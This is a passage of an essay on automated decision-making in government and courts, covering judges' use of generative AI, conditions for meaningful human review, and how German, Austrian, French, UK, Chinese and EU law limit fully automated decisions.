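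Some judges already use these models. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports on a survey of 502 randomly selected US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60 per cent had used generative AI, but fewer than a quarter used it daily or weekly. Since most of the judges did not reply, the true shares may be quite different.

Judge Rodriguez of the federal district court in western Texas, one of the survey's co-authors, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has reached his decision. Deciding first keeps the model's first suggestion from influencing the decision. Schlegel, also a judge, gives similar advice in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, warning that AI may shape judges' analysis and magnify their confirmation bias if they use it before reading the record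 and hearing the arguments.

But deciding first has a drawback if the model then writes the reasons. A judge who drafts her own opinion sometimes finds that she cannot justify the result she had in mind, and changes it. If a model drafts the opinion, she may never notice the problem, because the model can produce a fluent justification for either result. Before signing, she could also ask the model for the best argument against her decision.

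In the largest experiment with judges so far, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts into three groups. The first received a custom-built assistant, JudgeGPT, and training in how to use it. The second received AI access with only general training, and the third received general training without access. Judges with the tailored training were more likely to adopt the tool. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents, compared with 22 in the EU, and had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024.

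Fewer pending cases would benefit people who have waited years for a ruling. But the number of cases a court clears does not measure how often its judges caught the assistant's mistakes. To find that out, researchers would have to give judges drafts containing known errors of fact and law.

### What a reviewer would need

Suppose an official must review 60 flagged files in a seven-hour day, which gives her seven minutes for each if she takes no break. That is enough time to read the score and the register entry, but not to telephone Ms A and examine the lease. If a proper check takes 35 minutes, she can complete 12 a day, so the office needs five officials instead of one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews studies suggesting that time pressure can increase reliance on software. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore includes limiting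 the workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during reviews.

Office procedures can also push reviewers towards agreement. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. Suppose agreeing with a flag takes the official two minutes and rejecting it takes 20. To finish all 60 files, she can reject at most 16. In the earlier example, about three-quarters of the flagged households were honest, so she ought to reject about 45. An office could remove this pressure by requiring reasons for agreement too and allowing enough time for both.

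The official also needs information that does not come from the software, including Ms A's own account. The official could read the file and record a provisional view before seeing the score. Green considers this kind of procedure promising, and some experiments have found that it improves how people use algorithmic advice.

The reviewer also needs the authority to depart from the system's output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that overseers must have enough causal power over the system and its effects, and access to the relevant facts. A caseworker lacks that power if she can write "I disagree" in a comment box but the payment stops anyway. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, also recommends examining the reviewer's competence, diligence and independence. Melanie Fink adds the reviewer's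 working environment, according to Leiden University's (2026) summary of her chapter on the EU's oversight rules.

Reviewers' formal authority to override a system is of little use if exercising it can damage their careers. The EDPS notes that they may be afraid to override a system in case it later proves to have been right. In a benefits office, clearing a claimant is riskier for the official than stopping a payment. An auditor will find her name on the file if she clears someone who turns out to be cheating, but probably nobody will ever notice if she stops an honest claimant's payment and the claimant gives up. The EDPS checklist would let reviewers halt the entire system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a general fault, whereas Robodebt's compliance officers had no comparable power.

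Finally, the office should record the reviewer's reasons, so that Ms A can challenge them and others can check the review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests random audits to detect officials who approve outputs faster than anyone could examine them, and monitoring of how often officials override the system. An official who never overrides it, or seems to override it at random, is probably not exercising meaningful oversight.

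The override rate alone can mislead. Suppose the office mixes 80 test files into a month's work, half with a correct flag and half with a wrong one. One official rejects 30 of the wrong flags and 4 of the correct ones. Her colleague rejects 17 of each. Both have rejected 34 flags, but the colleague did no better than chance at telling wrong flags from correct ones. The EDPS recommends planting errors like this, as long as it does not affect real people or impair the reviewers' performance. It also wants more than one person to review high-stakes decisions independently, which roughly doubles the staff required.

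### Judges as overseers

Judges should meet many of these conditions better than caseworkers do. They have legal training, a duty to give reasons and protection against dismissal. But Banks (2026) argues in *Judges-in-the-loop* that overseeing high-risk decision support is too big a task for the judges who use it to do alone. Banks considers their professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases. The EU's AI Act requires courts that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court may be tempted to assign it to the judge who already reads every output.

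Reviewing one output is different from overseeing a system. A judge who receives a risk score for a defendant can compare it with what she has heard in court. She can't tell from that case whether the tool overestimates the risk for everyone from a certain district, and she may lack the statistical training to investigate. She also can't retrain the tool or cancel the contract. In *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026), Banks proposes involving judges through dedicated bodies that would cover both the design of a system and the review of its results, as a more reliable way to protect judicial values and fundamental rights.

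Such bodies could do the statistical work, but they could also threaten the judges' independence they are supposed to protect. If a ministry controlled the body, and the body published how often each judge overrode the tool, a judge might follow the tool to avoid attention. The body would have to be independent of the government that bought the tool, and it should not be able to discipline judges for how they decide cases.

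### Automate fully, or leave the decision to people?

People who accept that human review is often weak draw opposite conclusions. Some would remove the reviewer, let the software decide, and spend the money on testing the system and correcting its errors. Huq's preference for system-wide checks and Coglianese's comparison with a tested thermometer support this approach. Others think that if a decision is safe only when a competent person checks it, and most offices cannot provide such a person, offices should not automate that decision. The EDPS partly agrees, holding that nobody should put a system into use while it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

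Green rejects a general answer and instead asks how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Software decides alone or nearly alone | People decide, with software only where research shows that it helps |

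A child benefit with fixed conditions belongs at the bottom left if the register is reliable, while a prison sentence belongs on the right however good the software is. Green would require an agency to show by experiment that a combination of people and software works before adopting it, first with volunteers and then with the officials who would use it. The agency would have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. This is demanding, and Green does not require a similar test of officials who decide without software, which is his default. But the procedure at least makes the agency's leaders answer for adopting the system.

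Part of his scepticism comes from the argument that checking a prediction is harder than making one. That is true when the reviewer has to judge whether 0.82 is the right score, but some checks are easier than the prediction. Finding all the households with an undeclared partner is difficult, but one birth certificate can show that the second adult in Ms A's flat is her brother. Review is more likely to work when the software points to a fact that someone can look up.

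To choose between the two conclusions, an office could compare officials working alone, software working alone, and officials who review the software's output. It would randomly assign similar files to each group, then investigate every file thoroughly to establish the right answer. Suppose each group handles 10,000 files, and the officials alone make 1,000 mistakes, the software alone 600 and the reviewers 800. The reviewers are then adding mistakes, which favours full automation. If the reviewers made only 300 mistakes, that would be a strong reason to keep them. With only 100 files in each group, the original error rates would give 10, 6 and 8 mistakes, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

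Full automation would also need evidence that the program applies the same condition as the statute, that its mistakes do not mainly affect one group, and that the office can find and reverse them quickly. Even if the error rate were low, the office would still need the legal power to automate the decision.

The averages may also hide good reviewers. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions and found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. This result partly supports automation, but it is also a reason to find out what those judges know and give their colleagues access to it.

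The case against automating a decision would be strongest if reviewers kept accepting serious errors even with enough time and independent information, and if an appeal could not repair the harm, as when a child goes into care. Evidence about how experts decide is less conclusive. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) finds that language models on their own do not replicate the way child welfare caseworkers decide, through repeated discussion, and argues that tools should centre on the caseworkers' discretion. Volokh would answer that a different method may still give good results, so the two should be compared by their results.

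Such a comparison is impossible for questions like whether the separated couple are still partners, because no investigation can establish the right answer. That is a reason to leave these questions to a person who must justify the decision, and to let a court settle what the statute means.

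## Where laws draw the line between human and automated decisions

Most legislatures have decided what officials may leave to software without waiting for experiments. In German law, the limit depends on whether a decision leaves the authority a choice, in French law on whether somebody can explain the decision, and in EU law on how much harm it could do. Several countries have changed their rules since 2025, mostly to allow more automation.

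### Germany: no discretion and no room for assessment

The 1947 constitution of the German state of Bremen declares that "man outranks technology and machines", as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note in *Germany* (2026), a survey of the country's law on automated administration. At the federal level, Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for assessment. The section dates from the 2017 reform that introduced fully automated procedures.

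Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the facts meet the conditions of a rule. A council that "may" tow an illegally parked car, for example, can decide to leave it. Room for assessment is the freedom to judge whether the facts meet those conditions. It exists in the few areas where courts largely accept the authority's view, and the usual example is an examiner's mark.

The first condition reflects the principle of legality, because lawmakers rather than the office choose which procedures to automate. Lawmakers have rarely used this power. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration as examples. The second condition reflects the argument that a person should handle unforeseen cases, because it rules out automating decisions in which officials may depart from the usual result.

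But Hildebrandt's argument implies that anyone who says a rule leaves no discretion has already interpreted it. The statute in Ms A's case "allows" the office to stop the benefit of a claimant who has not declared a partner. One lawyer could read this as giving the office a choice, so that it may spare somebody who misunderstood the form, while another could read it as a power that the office must use whenever the conditions are met. Section 35a would forbid full automation on the first reading but permit it on the second, provided that another legal provision authorised it.

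Even on the second reading, somebody has to decide who counts as a partner. German lawyers do not treat vague wording as discretion if a court can fully review how the authority applied it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of "prevailing public interest". In law, a decision that depends on this phrase has one correct answer, although two scholars argued in 2018 that an algorithm could not find it. (A language model can now at least produce a reasoned answer.) Some writers would therefore confine section 35a to simple decisions, but the drafting history does not support a broader reading of the exclusion. The section protects the authority's freedom to choose, but not Ms A's chance to argue about the word "partner", which matters more to Hildebrandt.

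An authority can also give up its discretion. Suppose the law lets a council cancel a parking fine for good reason, and the council adopts a guideline that it will do so only for drivers with a hospital certificate from the same day. A program can check for the certificate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call such guidelines a borderline case of permissible automation. If courts accept them, the council can change which of its decisions may be automated under section 35a without asking parliament.

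German tax and social welfare law use a more flexible test, which permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. In tax law, an official must review the return when a risk management system finds something unusual, when a random check selects the return, or when the taxpayer asks for it in a special field on the form. The system's criteria are secret.

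Under general administrative law and social welfare law, an authority that automates its decisions must also consider relevant facts that the person provides and the automatic procedure would not have found. If Ms A wrote that the second adult was her brother, the office could not ignore it. This is a valuable safeguard against the two-adult program, but neither code specifies how she should submit such facts. She would also have to know, before the office decided, that the second adult mattered.

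A decision that breaches section 35a is unlawful but usually not void, so it stands unless somebody challenges it. A court may disregard the breach, since German law treats some procedural errors as irrelevant. The consequences can be more serious if software exercised discretion that the law reserves for people.

The section does not limit software that only advises officials, and German law has few barriers to such software. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop using their discretion and accept the software's recommendations. A strict rule for full automation can therefore push an office towards nominal human review, which has the weaknesses Green found.

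### Bavaria and Austria relax their rules

Bavaria did not copy section 35a, and its 2022 digital law, the *BayDiG*, does not exclude discretionary decisions from full automation. The law requires authorities to check fully automated systems regularly for suitability, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to provide suitable controls and legal protection where they use AI.

In December 2026 the Bavarian parliament went further and passed a law that expressly lets AI make discretionary decisions in any administrative procedure. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the head of the state chancellery, Florian Herrmann, named subsidies, public procurement, admission to markets and simple building permits as the most sensible places to start. People can still challenge decisions in court. Herrmann argued that AI would allow decisions to draw on broader knowledge, and that courts also overturn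 decisions made by people. Volokh and Coglianese make similar arguments.

The opposition in Bavaria made several of the arguments for keeping decisions with people. The Greens accepted automation of standard procedures but wanted people to decide where experience and tact matter, and called the law a blank cheque. The Social Democrat Horst Arnold predicted so many lawsuits that the law would only move bureaucracy into the courts. Hildebrandt made much the same forecast about people whom software misclassifies. A count of lawsuits in Bavaria may soon show whether these forecasts are right.

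Discretion is hard to automate well. Suppose 60 traders apply for 40 market pitches. The town may want variety, reliable traders and a fair chance for newcomers, and no statute fixes how much each should count. A model trained on past allocations would probably favour the traders who always had a pitch. The town could instead write down its weights and let software apply them. The resulting decisions would be easier to contest, but people would have made the discretionary choice when they set the weights.

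Austria's general procedure act required a person to approve every official decision, according to the explanatory notes of the Parlament Österreich. On 23 September 2026 the lower house voted to let authorities issue written decisions entirely by software, using either fixed rules or AI. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, reports that the minister responsible gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. The upper house still had to consent, which observers expected to be a formality. The rules were to take effect once the government had promulgated them.

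The person affected can have a human review the decision, but only by reacting within two weeks. In *KI-Bescheide in Österreich*, the AI consultant Januschewsky (2026) calls this a "Human on Request". Januschewsky supports automated decisions in principle but thinks the law goes too far by making citizens ask for human review. That requirement seems acceptable for a small fee, but two weeks is short when the decision takes away someone's rent money. The Michigan case showed the harm that can result when an agency treats a failure to respond as an answer.

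The same Austrian reform extends what officials call "no-stop procedures", in which an authority provides a benefit without an application. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) names the existing family allowance and automatic tax assessments for employees as models. Germany's digital ministry, the BMDS, likewise describes plans to pay child benefit without an application. Lawmakers rely here on the decision being in the person's favour, which removes much of the need for a hearing.

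Section 35a may change. Germany's federal government said in a progress report that it aimed to put a bill amending the Administrative Procedure Act to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026). The industry association Bitkom says the government's modernisation agenda includes a legal basis for fully automated decisions. Neither document shows whether the ban on automating discretion would remain.

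### France: no algorithm that rewrites its own rules

In 2018 the French parliament allowed authorities to decide about people by algorithm alone in more circumstances. Opponents challenged the law before France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel (2018). They argued that officials would give up assessing individual situations. They also argued that if an algorithm could revise its own rules, the authority would not know which rule it had applied and nobody could publish the rule in advance. Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes raised similar concerns that year about rules that algorithms learn.

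The court upheld the law that June. It reasoned that the software may only apply rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance, and that these must conform to existing law. It also relied on three conditions:

- **Disclosure:** the decision states that an algorithm produced it, and the authority explains the algorithm's main features to the person on request.
- **Appeal:** the person can ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone when it does so.
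- **No sensitive data:** the algorithm does not use data such as a person's health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

If an authority cannot disclose the main features of an algorithm without revealing a protected secret, it is not allowed to decide by that algorithm alone. The Houston judge took a similar view of the secret formula for scoring teachers. The appeal condition is stronger than an ordinary right to human review, because it prevents an office from answering a complaint by running the program again.

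In the best-known part of the ruling, the court concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on a self-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. The court reasoned that the authority must control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case.

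This does not ban every learned model. Suppose the housing office retrains its fraud model each summer and a manager approves the new version before anyone uses it. The model has not revised its rules without validation. The greater obstacle is the office's duty to explain to Ms A in detail how it reached her score, since the manager may know only that the model performed well on last year's files. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, worded much like the court's decision, was meant to stop authorities from using algorithms they no longer control and cannot explain, such as deep learning.

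The French line therefore depends partly on the state of technology. Better methods of explanation would allow authorities to automate more, whereas Germany would still exclude discretionary decisions from automation even if a model's outputs could be explained perfectly. Bayamlıoğlu could object that a detailed explanation is not a justification. But the court allows the algorithm to apply only existing law, so a clear explanation of how house moves raised Ms A's score would help her show that the decision was unlawful.

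A rapporteur in the Sénat (2022), the upper house of the French parliament, proposed a stricter limit, under which software could apply legal rules only to facts already established and legally classified on some other basis. An official would first have to find that the man was Ms A's partner, and the software could then work out the consequences. This proposal is closer to Hildebrandt's position than any of the laws described here, because it leaves the interpretation to a person. The law that the constitutional court upheld does not include this limit.

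Its safeguards also do not settle what happens when an official takes part only nominally. According to an official report published by Vie publique, courts and researchers have questioned how much people contribute to decisions that authorities describe as only partly automated. The report also mentions complaints about Affelnet, a system that allocates school places.

### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

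After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept Article 22, which allows solely automated decisions with significant effects only in a few circumstances. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a looser rule, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make most such decisions if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

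The old restriction now applies mainly to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. An organisation that uses these data needs either the person's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest. The act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as such involvement.

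The reform reflects the view, also held by Huq and Coglianese, that society should permit automation and correct its errors. Unlike them, it relies more on individual complaints than on tests of the whole system. A British housing office would no longer need a specific exception in data protection law to stop Ms A's benefit by software, but it would still need the housing statute to give it the power to do so.

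### China: AI may assist judges but not replace them

China's Supreme People's Court stated in its 2022 opinions on the use of AI by courts that AI may not replace judges, however far the technology develops. Courts may use AI results only for reference, and judges must make every ruling and remain responsible for it. Users may decline an AI system's help or stop using it at any time. The opinions are guidance to the lower courts, not a statute.

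This rule does not depend on how well machines perform, so a program that won Volokh's contest would still not qualify as a judge. Its emphasis on responsibility resembles Tasioulas's argument from answerability. But a human judge alone is not enough for Hildebrandt. She wants closure from an independent court, and Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

The words "for reference" also allow automated systems to influence decisions a great deal. The system in Shanghai that alerts judges when their drafts depart from earlier rulings is compatible with the rule, since the judge still decides. But a judge who expects a superior to ask about each alert may find it easier to follow the earlier rulings.

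### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems by their possible effects on people. Its list of high-risk uses covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also covers credit scoring, some assessments of the risk that a person will offend, and systems that help courts establish facts or interpret and apply the law. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people.

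A fraud model that stops payments at a score of 0.80 clearly belongs on the list. A housing office might argue that a model used only to choose whom to visit does not belong there, because it neither assesses eligibility nor revokes anything. The wording leaves some room for this argument, although the office makes the visits to find out who is eligible.

The act has a more important gap for simple programs. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and the program that counts registered adults would therefore probably fall outside the act. This boundary fits the argument of Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes, but it leaves out simple rules, which caused the largest proven losses in the record of government failures. The GDPR and ordinary administrative law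 still apply to such programs.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The article does not require a person to make each decision. It makes oversight possible, but whether overseers have time for it depends on the office that uses the system.

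Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that relies on the output of a listed high-risk system, significantly affects them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must explain its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions an official makes with a system's help. If an official stopped Ms A's benefit partly because of her score, she could ask what part the score had played. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

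These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, credit and courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027. Under the act as first adopted, public authorities have until August 2030 to adapt older systems.

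Since February 2025, the law has prohibited using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The system may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The prohibition resembles the objection to judging Ms A by her house moves.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would set out when an organisation may make automated decisions, instead of granting a right with exceptions. The grounds would remain a contract, legal authority or explicit consent.

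The proposal's main practical effect would be on contracts. Lawyers disagree about whether an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract when an employee could have made it. Under the proposal, the possibility of a human decision would no longer matter. A lender could automate its refusals more confidently, even if it had enough staff to read every application. The change would matter less to a housing office, which relies on legal authority rather than a contract.

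The Commission presented this as a clarification, which is partly fair because the Court of Justice already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. But the new wording would make automation look like an ordinary option, so courts may read the exceptions more broadly. A separate amendment postponed the AI Act's duties but did not change Article 22. The present wording applies unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a new one.

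### Six criteria and five decisions

These laws use six main criteria. In Germany the criterion is whether the decision involves discretion, in the AI Act it is how much is at stake, and in France it is whether the authority can explain the decision. The GDPR accepts consent as one ground for automation, and Austria's no-stop procedures require an outcome that favours the person. The sixth criterion, reversibility, appears in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments. The Directive assigns decisions to four levels according to their impact, including how long the impact lasts and how easily the department can reverse it. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

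| | Parking fine | Child benefit from the birth register | Fraud finding | Disability assessment | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discretion or judgment** | Little, except to cancel it | Almost none | Much, about intent | Much | Much |
| **Stakes** | Low | Moderate | High | High | Very high |
| **Reversible** | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| **Easy to explain** | Yes | Yes | Not if it rests on a score | Not if a learned model decides | Not if a learned model decides |
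| **Free consent** | No | Possible | No | Doubtful | No |
| **Favours the person** | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |

Consent is the least useful of these criteria for public decisions. Nobody freely agrees to a fine, and a disabled person who needs financial support cannot take her claim to a competing state. Consent makes more sense in private arbitration, where Volokh would let companies try an AI judge first.

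The writers did not all discuss these five decisions, but their arguments suggest what they would say. They would largely agree on the *parking fine*. Sunstein and Coglianese would let software issue it, because a tested program is cheap and consistent. Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes would have little reason to object to a rule that people consciously designed. Hildebrandt would want a driver to be able to dispute in court the interpretation of the rule built into the program. Tasioulas's demand for answerability would matter less here, and an official could meet most of it by hearing the driver with the sick passenger.

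They would also accept automatic child benefit when the register contains the relevant facts. Hildebrandt could point out that even here somebody has interpreted the statute, for example by deciding which parent the program pays when a child alternates weeks between them. An office can meet her concern by sending disputed cases and possible refusals to a person.

They disagree about who should make the *fraud finding*. Hildebrandt would leave it to an official, under the control of a court, because "partner" and "intent" both need interpretation. Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes would reject a finding that rests on a learned score, though an office could still use the score to choose whom to visit if it could account for the choice. Huq might favour a well-calibrated model for that selection, but his exception for moral judgments seems to cover a finding that someone meant to cheat. Volokh would consider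 using a program if it had judged recorded testimony better than people do. For now, the case for an official is stronger, because somebody has to look at the man's lease and a family can lose its home over a wrong accusation.

In a disability assessment, Coglianese would ask whether a program meets the law's objective at least as well as the existing assessors. That objective is hard to state mathematically, because the legal test is how far a condition limits a particular person's life. Hildebrandt would want Mr B to be able to argue about the criteria, and Bayamlıoğlu would want him to learn which ones the system used. Tasioulas would prefer an assessor who can answer for the judgment. All of them could probably accept software that approves the clearest claims and leaves every possible refusal to a person. But French law would prevent an authority from approving claims by algorithm alone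 if the algorithm used health data, so a rule meant to protect disabled people could also delay their claims.

Volokh is almost alone in being willing to let a program impose a prison sentence, and only after it had been shown to work well elsewhere. Sunstein's evidence on bail supports using software to predict reoffending, but that prediction is only one part of sentencing. Hildebrandt would insist on an independent court. Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes would deny that a pattern in past sentences shows what an offender deserves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want the sentence to come from a judge who could also be judged by others.

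Lawmakers mostly agree with the critics on sentencing. In China only judges may make rulings, and the preamble to the AI Act says that humans must make the final decisions in court. French law forbids courts to base a ruling about someone's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates their personality. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* also required a judge to decide, but it let the judge consult a secret risk score first. An offender in France could object to the score itself, whereas Loomis had to show how much it had influenced the judge.
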